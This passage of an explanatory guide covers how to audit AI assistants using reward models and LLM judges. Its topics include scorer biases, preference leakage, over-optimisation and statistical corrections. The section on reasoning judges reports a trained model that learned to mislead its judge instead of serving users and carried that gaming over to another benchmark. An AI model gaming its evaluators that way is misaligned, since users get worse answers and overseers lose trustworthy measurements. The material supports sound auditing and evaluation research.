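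Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference, but asking for the worst thing did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Most models spread their scores more widely among positive words than among negative ones on the positive questions, but five of the ten did the opposite on the negative question. A test that uses only one wording can therefore mislead evaluators about what a scorer rewards.

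Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. All ten models showed this on the "best" question, but positive words are also more common in English. After adjustment for how positive each word is, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

Some of the lowest scores went to terms for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Users of EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,590th on average. A search of the small Gemma-based model for the lowest-scoring two- and three-token answers turned up the word "Jews" both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. Low scores on both questions suggest a penalty for mentioning the group at all. Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training causes this, because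 identity terms appear often in the responses that annotators reject, but developers document their data too poorly for anyone to check.

### Values inherited from the base model

The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models had trained both on the same preference data but from different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model explains the difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used the same ten reward models and 54 questions, half positive and half negative. They replaced hand-picked examples with word lists that psychologists had validated. One list separates agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

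On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the values in both groups follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

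Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same split was already present in the base models. For each word, Christian and colleagues compared the probability that a Gemma model gives it as an answer, p, with the probability that a Llama model does, q:

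difference = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the difference is 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44 in Llama's favour. The first factor, q − p, keeps out words that neither model would use, whose probabilities can differ a thousandfold without affecting any answer. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the largest difference in Llama's favour, and "Love" had the second largest in Gemma's, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

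### How much preference data weakens the effect

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run that went through 77,000 preference pairs twice, the gap in values between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through, before the models had seen every pair once. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap. Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

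That figure is specific to two small models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other families. A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs, far more than in these experiments, so its base model may matter less, but an auditor would have to test that.

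### From one word to a full response

Reward models learn from full responses, so a single word is unlike almost anything in their training data. Results from one-word answers can even suggest the wrong direction of bias. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on African American Language (also called African American English or AAVE) and several other dialects. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 higher as one-word answers than tokens found only in Standard American English, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". But when the models scored answers to complete reasoning problems, writing the problem in African American Language lowered the score on some tasks and raised it on others.

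One reason for the mismatch is that "wanna" and "calculate" don't mean the same thing, so the one-word test mixes dialect with meaning. Token search is therefore best used to find possible biases, which the auditor can test on full responses. To test for agency and communion, the auditor could write 200 pairs of equally good answers to requests for career advice, with one answer stressing independence and the other stressing family. If the answers that stress independence score higher in far more than half of the pairs, the scorer could bias an audit of two assistants that give different advice.

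### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of dialect on 17 reward models. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 items, and translated the rest from mainstream American English into African American Language. The translation used grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents.

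| Comparison | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on original and translated items | Lower on translated items for all 17, by 1 to 7 points (average 4) |
| Scores of original and translated responses | Mainstream version higher for all 17, with d from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Scores of the human-written pairs | Mainstream version higher for six models, African American Language higher for nine, no clear difference for two |
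| Replies to a question in African American Language | Mainstream reply higher for all 17, with d from 0.34 to 0.85 |

The loss of accuracy could affect safety. One model scored a refusal higher when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored a reply that supplied a PIN higher when the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The human-written pairs make the size of the bias uncertain because they have no prompts and look little like an assistant's replies, so a reward model's scores for them may mean little. The translated texts have the right format but can sound unnatural. Reviewers of one set of translation rules rated the results 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so part of the penalty may be for odd wording rather than dialect.

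A higher score for a reply in standard English is not necessarily a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. Users who speak a dialect should decide whether a scorer rewards replies written in it.

In Elle's reasoning problems, the question changed dialect but the correct answer stayed the same. Averaged over the ten models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems and 0.04 higher on maths, though the maths difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The African American Language version scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. No effect size (d) exceeded 0.25. These differences compare scores for two prompts, so they include any prompt offset that comes with each wording. A comparison of average scores for two groups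 of users would also include such offsets.

Generative models have related biases. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all favoured standard continuations of text in African American English, much as the reward models favoured mainstream replies. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same intent, but those in African American Language got worse ratings. The difference grew when a model was given both tweets together, although other versions of Llama did not show this consistently.

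Using pairwise verdicts to avoid ties may increase a judge's dialect bias when the two responses differ in dialect. A reward model that scores each response alone avoids the effect of direct comparison, but it does not remove the bias itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) makes the same distinction for languages, testing judges separately on pairs in one language and pairs that mix two.

### Statements of identity

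Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used a simpler edit, adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of a response and leaving the rest unchanged. They trained their own reward models, partly on answers from Reddit forums, where upvotes show which of two answers readers preferred. Unlike most reward models, these read both responses together.

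A Llama-based model trained on legal advice scored a response that began "I am a woman." higher than the identical response without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and higher than the version with "I am a man." 90% of the time. It scored the version with "I am black." higher than the one with "I am white." 79% of the time. These win rates don't show how strong the bias is, because even a tiny margin counts as a win.

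The effect on accuracy is more informative. Without any added sentence, the model scored the better answer higher about 79% of the time. When a sentence was added only to the worse answer, accuracy fell by 18 points for "I am a woman." and by 15 for "I am black." The added sentence therefore sometimes outweighed a real difference in quality.

The bias came mainly from the preference data. Before training, the base models differed in which added sentences they favoured. After training on the Reddit data, they all favoured "woman" over "man". After training on Anthropic's preference data, which has machine-written responses, they favoured responses with no added sentence. A personal statement probably looks normal in a Reddit answer but out of place in an assistant's.

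This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that reward models inherit values from their base models, because the two studies measured different things. Preference data from Reddit may contain many cues about personal statements but few about whether freedom matters more than love. The base model's tendencies are more likely to persist on topics where the data contain few cues.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen identity sentences and the original label. Identity sentences then had much less effect on accuracy, and accuracy on unedited responses barely changed. The remedy also partly worked for identities missing from the added copies. But it requires retraining, so an auditor with a finished reward model can only test for the bias.

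Generative judges also respond to labels giving a text's author, date or source, and their explanations rarely mention these labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of responses with invented labels for the author's gender, ethnicity, age or education, or for the text's date or source, and then swapped the labels. Education, date and source had strong effects. Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on factual answers and 16 on creative writing, yet its explanations never mentioned the date. Each test used only 100 pairs, so the exact figures are rough, but reading a judge's explanations clearly cannot replace swapping the labels. Rerunning the judge cannot replace it either, because Norman, Rivera and Hughes found in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that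 a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still strongly favour one position.

### Whose opinions score highly

Some audit prompts ask about contested issues, where no answer is correct. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with how 60 groups of Americans answered 493 survey questions. Each reward model scored every answer option, and a softmax turned the scores for a question into shares. If three options score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle measured how close these shares were to the shares of each group that chose each option.

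The overall match with people varied mostly by model. In a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. Part of that range may only reflect how widely each model spreads its scores, since doubling the scores in the example would raise the first share from 67% to 87%.

The order of the groups was more consistent. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 overall, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. This doesn't prove that the models share those groups' views, because models whose scores are spread fairly evenly over the options will match any group whose members are divided.

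Elle also tried to change the result by describing a person from the target group in the prompt. The effects were very small, and the match was often better without the description. An auditor therefore can't correct a scalar model by specifying a group in the prompt. The seven models date from 2023, so newer ones may have different leanings.

### Separating the scorer's gap from the assistant's

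In a fairness audit, a gap in scores between groups combines any difference in the quality of the assistant's answers with any bias in the scorer. Suppose an auditor writes 500 questions in mainstream English, and speakers of African American Language rewrite each one in their dialect. The assistant answers all 1,000 questions in mainstream English. Its answers score an average of 2.1 for the mainstream questions and 1.5 for the dialect versions, a measured gap of 0.6.

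The auditor now rescores the answers to the African American Language questions as replies to the mainstream versions. The average score rises from 1.5 to 1.9, even though the answers are identical and the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The scorer therefore accounts for 0.4 of the gap, leaving 0.2 attributable to the assistant.

In symbols, let x₁ and y₁ be the mainstream question and its answer, and x₂ and y₂ the African American Language question and its answer. Then

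r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂)] + [r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₂)]

which here is 0.6 = 0.2 + 0.4. The first bracket compares two answers to the same question, so the prompt offset cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.2 means that annotators would prefer the answer to the mainstream question about 55% of the time. The second bracket holds the answer fixed and contains both the prompt offset and any penalty for the dialect. An audit that reported the full 0.6 as unfairness by the assistant would overstate it threefold.

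The scorer may not cause the whole gap. On Elle's reasoning problems, nine language models were 3.09 percentage points less accurate when the question was in African American Language.

### What the subtraction assumes

The calculation assumes that the scorer's penalty is the same for every answer. The auditor can check this by also scoring the answers to the mainstream questions as replies to the African American Language versions.

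| Wording of the question | Answers first given to mainstream questions | Answers first given to African American Language questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| African American Language | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The scorer's gap is 0.4 when calculated from the right-hand column, which leaves 0.2 for the assistant, and 0.3 when calculated from the middle column, which leaves 0.3. The scores provide no basis for preferring either calculation, so the report should give the assistant's gap as 0.2 to 0.3.

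Swapping answers works only if each answer suits both versions of the question. If the assistant replies in the user's dialect or mentions the user's identity, someone has to rewrite the answer first, and paraphrasing alone can change a score. As a control, the auditor can have some answers rewritten in the same dialect and measure how much their scores change.

The matched pairs must also cover the same subjects as the audit. By Elle's figures, the scorer would favour standard English by 0.43 on algorithm problems and disfavour it by 0.14 on planning problems. Using one gap to correct for the other would introduce an error of 0.57, almost as large as the whole measured gap in the example.

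The two gaps can't be separated without matched texts. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares average reward scores for 2,000 papers from each of eight disciplines, assuming that a fair model would score expert writing equally in every field. But physics and economics abstracts differ in subject and style, and each paper's title serves as its prompt, so the prompt offset alone could make the averages unequal.

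Sampling error matters more after the subtraction because the remaining gap is smaller. If the differences behind the 0.2 have a standard deviation of 1.5, 500 questions give a margin of error of 0.13. With 100 questions the margin would be 0.29, which is larger than the gap itself, so the test couldn't show that the assistant has any gap. If the auditor instead estimates the scorer's gap on a separate set of 500 pairs with the same spread, the combined margin is about 0.19.

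Subtracting averages also doesn't correct for a scorer that is less accurate for one group. Suppose a new version of the assistant is truly better on 70% of questions in both dialects. A scorer that is 80% accurate, with errors equally likely in either direction, will give a win rate of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. If its accuracy is four points lower for African American Language, as it was on average in Mire and colleagues' test, the win rate for that dialect will come out at 60.4%. The update would seem to help speakers of African American Language slightly less, although it helped both groups equally.

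### Checking with a different base model

The auditor can repeat the analysis with reward models built on different base models, such as the Llama-based and Qwen-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. Score units differ between models, so the auditor should compare how often the answer to the mainstream question wins when both answers are scored under the same question. If the rate is 58% with one version and 50% with the other, the apparent unfairness depends on the scorer, and the auditor shouldn't report it as established.

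Agreement between scorers is weaker evidence, because scorers can share a bias. Kumar and colleagues' base models started with different preferences but ended up with the same bias because they were trained on the same data. The seven models in Elle's opinion study also ranked social groups similarly, though they came from several developers. A scorer from a different developer, trained on different preference data, is a better check, but it may still share the other scorers' faults if annotators and web text have the same biases.

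The 0.2 that remains after the subtraction is still the scorer's estimate of how much the answers differ in quality. If the reward model undervalues something that matters to one group, swapping the questions won't reveal it. The labelled sample should therefore include conversations from each group, graded partly by members of that group.

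## Scoring models that are related to the scorer or were trained against it

The tests for style and group bias assume that nobody shaped the assistant's responses to suit the scorer. If the company trained its new version against the auditor's reward model, the 58% win rate may show only that the training worked. A different reward model trained on the same preference data is only partly safer, because the two probably share many errors.

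### How training against a score goes wrong

A score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Picking high-scoring responses selects for both. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it can't be the whole explanation. It predicts that quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, but in their experiments quality eventually fell.

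One study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

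Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every response the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N selection,

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With d as the square root of KL, and α and β as fitted constants, the gold score rose by

d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

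For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold gain from best-of-N is 0.99 when N is 16, 1.25 when N is 1,000 and 1.16 when N is 60,000. An evaluator with only the small model's scores would report an improvement at each step.

One likely reason for the fall is that training moves the responses away from the kind the reward model learned to score. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and tested them on responses from four others. They attribute the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar text to the hidden state h. The score w · h equals the length of w, times the length of h, times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of w hardly changes in training, so the Bradley–Terry loss widens margins partly by lengthening h, and unfamiliar responses can then get extreme scores.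 Penalising batches whose total score is far from zero made the reward models more reliable on new prompts and on responses from new models, which an audit of a newly released assistant always involves.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term by only 11%. A preference dataset can therefore support only limited true improvement, and a score that keeps climbing well past those of earlier versions is suspect. These experiments selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a model, and no people took part.

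A developer can also train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there too, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results. A company's assurance that it used no reward model therefore doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

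### Why developers train against their relatives

The model a reward model was built from affects how well the reward model trains another model. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately against 17 reward models. Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table leaves out three poor reward models included as controls. Its last column gives the average score on a separate set of tests when the reward model only picked the best of 16 responses.

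| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 | 51.7–53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |

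The Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and picked the best responses, but they were among the worst to train against. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in fine-tuning was enough to cause this. Tulu-based reward models also did worse when they were trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in the final training.

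Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe and apply it to their own model, instead of using the published reward model. A developer who follows this advice trains against an in-house reward model that outsiders can't inspect. The developer then doesn't train directly against the auditor's public scorer, but that scorer may have been trained on the same public preference data as the in-house model.

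### Does shared descent bias an audit?

A reward model could be good for training related language models without overrating their responses, so Malik and colleagues tested for overrating separately. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked the responses to each prompt with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also ranked Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork's data did, so the preference data had an effect separate from that of the base model.

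This fits the earlier finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. But the test measured ranks, and nobody seems to have measured how many points the bias shifts win rates. It probably matters little in the example audit, because two versions of one company's assistant usually share a base model, so the bias would mostly cancel out. It could matter when an auditor ranks assistants from several companies with a scorer derived from one of them.

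### Judges and their own families

Researchers have studied the same bias much more closely in generative judges. The main difficulty is that a judge from a strong model family may prefer that family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare responses from the same four families, showing each pair in both orders. No judge graded its own output, and the responses from its own family came from a model of a different size. The table gives the average share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

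| Family that wrote the responses | Share won, own family judging | Share won, other families judging | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

A cruder method compares how a judge rates its own family's responses with how it rates those of other families. This makes Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi look fair (−0.4 points), but only because Qwen writes better answers and Yi writes worse ones. Holding the responses fixed and changing the judge, as in the table, removes this distortion. The bias also remained after Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons.

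Much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family seems to come from familiarity. A judge gave the average token in its own family's text about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' text, and adjusting for this reduced the preference by 61%. A scalar reward model also starts from a language model, so familiarity might explain its preference too, but Awuni and colleagues tested only judges. Their judges were also old and inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55% of cases when the order of the responses changed.

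Other studies suggest that the bias depends on the judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on their own text and found that eight favoured it, nine marked it down and three did neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B did the opposite. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect in its data. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, recent Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were somewhat lenient towards their own families over 7,489 judgements, but this didn't appear to change the ranking of the models. An auditor therefore has to test each judge they use, because no standard correction would fit them all.

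A judge that can't solve a problem will often accept wrong answers from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore takes the probability that a judge picks its own wrong answer and subtracts a baseline, the probability that it picks an equally weak model's wrong answer.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model from another company if that model was trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

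The leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. It is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over both students. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is higher by 10 points, or 20% of that average. The table gives results for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, both of which were built on Mistral 7B.

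| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama. It also depended on the training method. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between responses that the student had written. In most cases, then, a judge's influence on the text a model imitates seems to matter more than its influence on the preferences.

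When judges tried to recognise their students' text, their guesses were close to chance, so asking a judge whether it knows a text is not a useful test. The text did carry traces of its origin, since a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a repeat with newer judges, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling a judge to be impartial isn't much better than asking it whether it knows a text. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-4's bias towards its students was 17.8 points without special instructions and 18.3 with them. A correction fitted on held-out examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

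### Models trained against reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before grading are harder to exploit. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without, and then trained three small language models against each judge.

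The judges without reasoning grade in one step, so they are the closest counterpart here to a scalar reward model. They failed in the same way as Gao and colleagues' reward models. Models trained against one of these judges got increasingly high grades from it, in most cases reaching the maximum of 9, while their grades from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this failure but did not prevent it.

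With reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades rose as well. But when the researchers read 100 responses from one of the trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it was consistently misleading the judge instead of serving the user. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The same model was also tested on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts on which GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. By misleading a judge it had never trained against, it nearly matched OpenAI's o3, a frontier model of the time, which scored 92.4% and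 86.8%.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict the results of training against a judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), yet the models trained against the two turned out very differently. Liu and colleagues had also trained the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning. When they left out that step, the gold judge's grades fell during training, as they had with the judges that didn't reason. The gold judge was thus a poor independent check on judges trained on its reasoning.

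### Checking for independence

The easiest check is to ask the developer what was used to train the assistant. The question should cover reward models, judges and preference datasets, as well as the models that wrote or filtered its training text, since these can also cause leakage. The developer may decline to answer, or may not know because public datasets often contain text written by other models. Even a small amount of related text may be a problem. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with its share of the training data, with no safe threshold.

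As with group bias, a second scorer with a different base model and different preference data can expose errors peculiar to the first, but its agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

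k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and two judges would be worth 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible, but Kohli found about two effective votes on RewardBench as well.

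Choosing the two most accurate scorers may increase the overlap in their errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or share a developer or base. Using different types of scorer doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's high-confidence errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judges both overrate features such as length and list formatting, and traced these preferences to widely used training data. Averaging more scorers removes the errors they make separately, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that it doesn't remove the errors they all make.

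Human labels can reveal errors that every scorer shares. Suppose the scorer prefers the new version in 58% of 300 randomly chosen pairs, and people prefer it in 51%. A bias towards length or another ordinary bias could cause this gap, so the auditor should also measure it for an assistant that wasn't trained against the scorer. A much larger gap for the assistant trained against the scorer suggests over-optimisation. With 300 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of 5.7 points, and reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,070 pairs, so this check misses small effects. It also misses faults that annotators reward, such as confident mistakes they don't notice.

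Finally, someone should read the highest-scoring responses, because selection for the scorer's errors is strongest there. These should be the responses with the largest margins over another answer to the same prompt, since raw scores would mostly pick out prompts with high offsets. A random sample is a useful addition but not a substitute, because if 1% of responses exploit the scorer, a sample of 100 will include none of them about 37% of the time. Reading works best on exploits that look strange, and is much less likely to catch an assistant that gains a little on every response by sounding slightly too certain. In a medical or legal batch, it may take a specialist to notice that a high-scoring answer is wrong.

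## Correcting for scorer error and writing the audit report

The auditor has people grade a random part of the batch, called the labelled sample, and uses their grades to estimate how far the reported rate is from the true rate and correct it. Reading the highest-scoring responses may uncover a fault in the scorer, but it isn't enough to estimate this error.

### Repeatable but wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the auditor wants to know. Norman and colleagues tested 21 generative judges, collecting about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. The most reliable was Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.992 for agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Every pair appeared in both orders, yet the model chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, it picked the correct response only 64.5% of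 the time.

A scalar reward model that passes the acceptance test would score a perfect 1 for repeatability, but so would a script that graded each response by counting its letters. Readers can easily mistake this score for a measure of accuracy.

Agreement with human labels is better evidence, although a raw percentage can flatter the scorer. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

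kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Qwen3 8B on JudgeBench, this gives (0.645 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.29. On MT-Bench, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had kappas near 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But at that rate of chance agreement, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the percentages. An auditor who reports agreement should therefore state how the calculation treats ties.

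A scorer can also rank responses sensibly and still get the pass rate badly wrong. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with ratings from people who had worked in the relevant occupation. The workers rated 61.1% of 4,501 responses as usable without edits, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Opus and one fine-tuned judge each ordered about 60% of pairs as the workers did, but their average ratings differed by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale.

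Lyu and Thompson also tried choosing a judge on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half. When they chose the judge that ordered responses best, its acceptance rate was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points when they chose the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate. An auditor should therefore validate the scorer on pass rates before publishing a pass rate, and on pairs before publishing a win rate.

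### Correcting with error rates

Suppose a scorer flags 12% of 20,000 responses as containing a factual error. Human labels show that it flags 80% of the responses that really contain one (its true-positive rate) and 5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). If θ is the true share of faulty responses, then

flagged share = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

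Of the 2,400 flagged responses, about 1,493 are faulty and 907 are false alarms. The scorer also missed about 373 faulty ones.

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the flagged share.

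Uncertainty in the estimated error rates can cancel the benefit of using a scorer. In a random sample of 400 labeled responses, only about 37 are faulty, so the true-positive rate estimated from them is imprecise. Correcting with error rates from this sample gives a fault rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Estimating the fault rate from the 400 labels alone gives a standard error of 1.5 points.

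Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats the labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of scored responses. If a scorer is equally accurate on good and bad responses, it must be at least 85% accurate for the correction to help. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, which excludes most rare faults. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

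### Prediction-powered inference

The other correction, called prediction-powered inference, works without error rates. It measures how much the scorer overstates the pass rate on the labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the scorer's pass rate for the whole batch.

Suppose the scorer passes 81% of 20,000 responses. On 400 randomly chosen ones, it passes 80% and people pass 74%. The estimate is

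81% − (80% − 74%) = 75%

To find the standard error, the auditor also needs to know how often the scorer and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 56 of the 400 responses, or 14%. In 40 cases the scorer passes a response that people reject, and in 16 it fails one that people accept. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance formula that can be written as

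variance = s(1 − s)/n + (d − g²)/m

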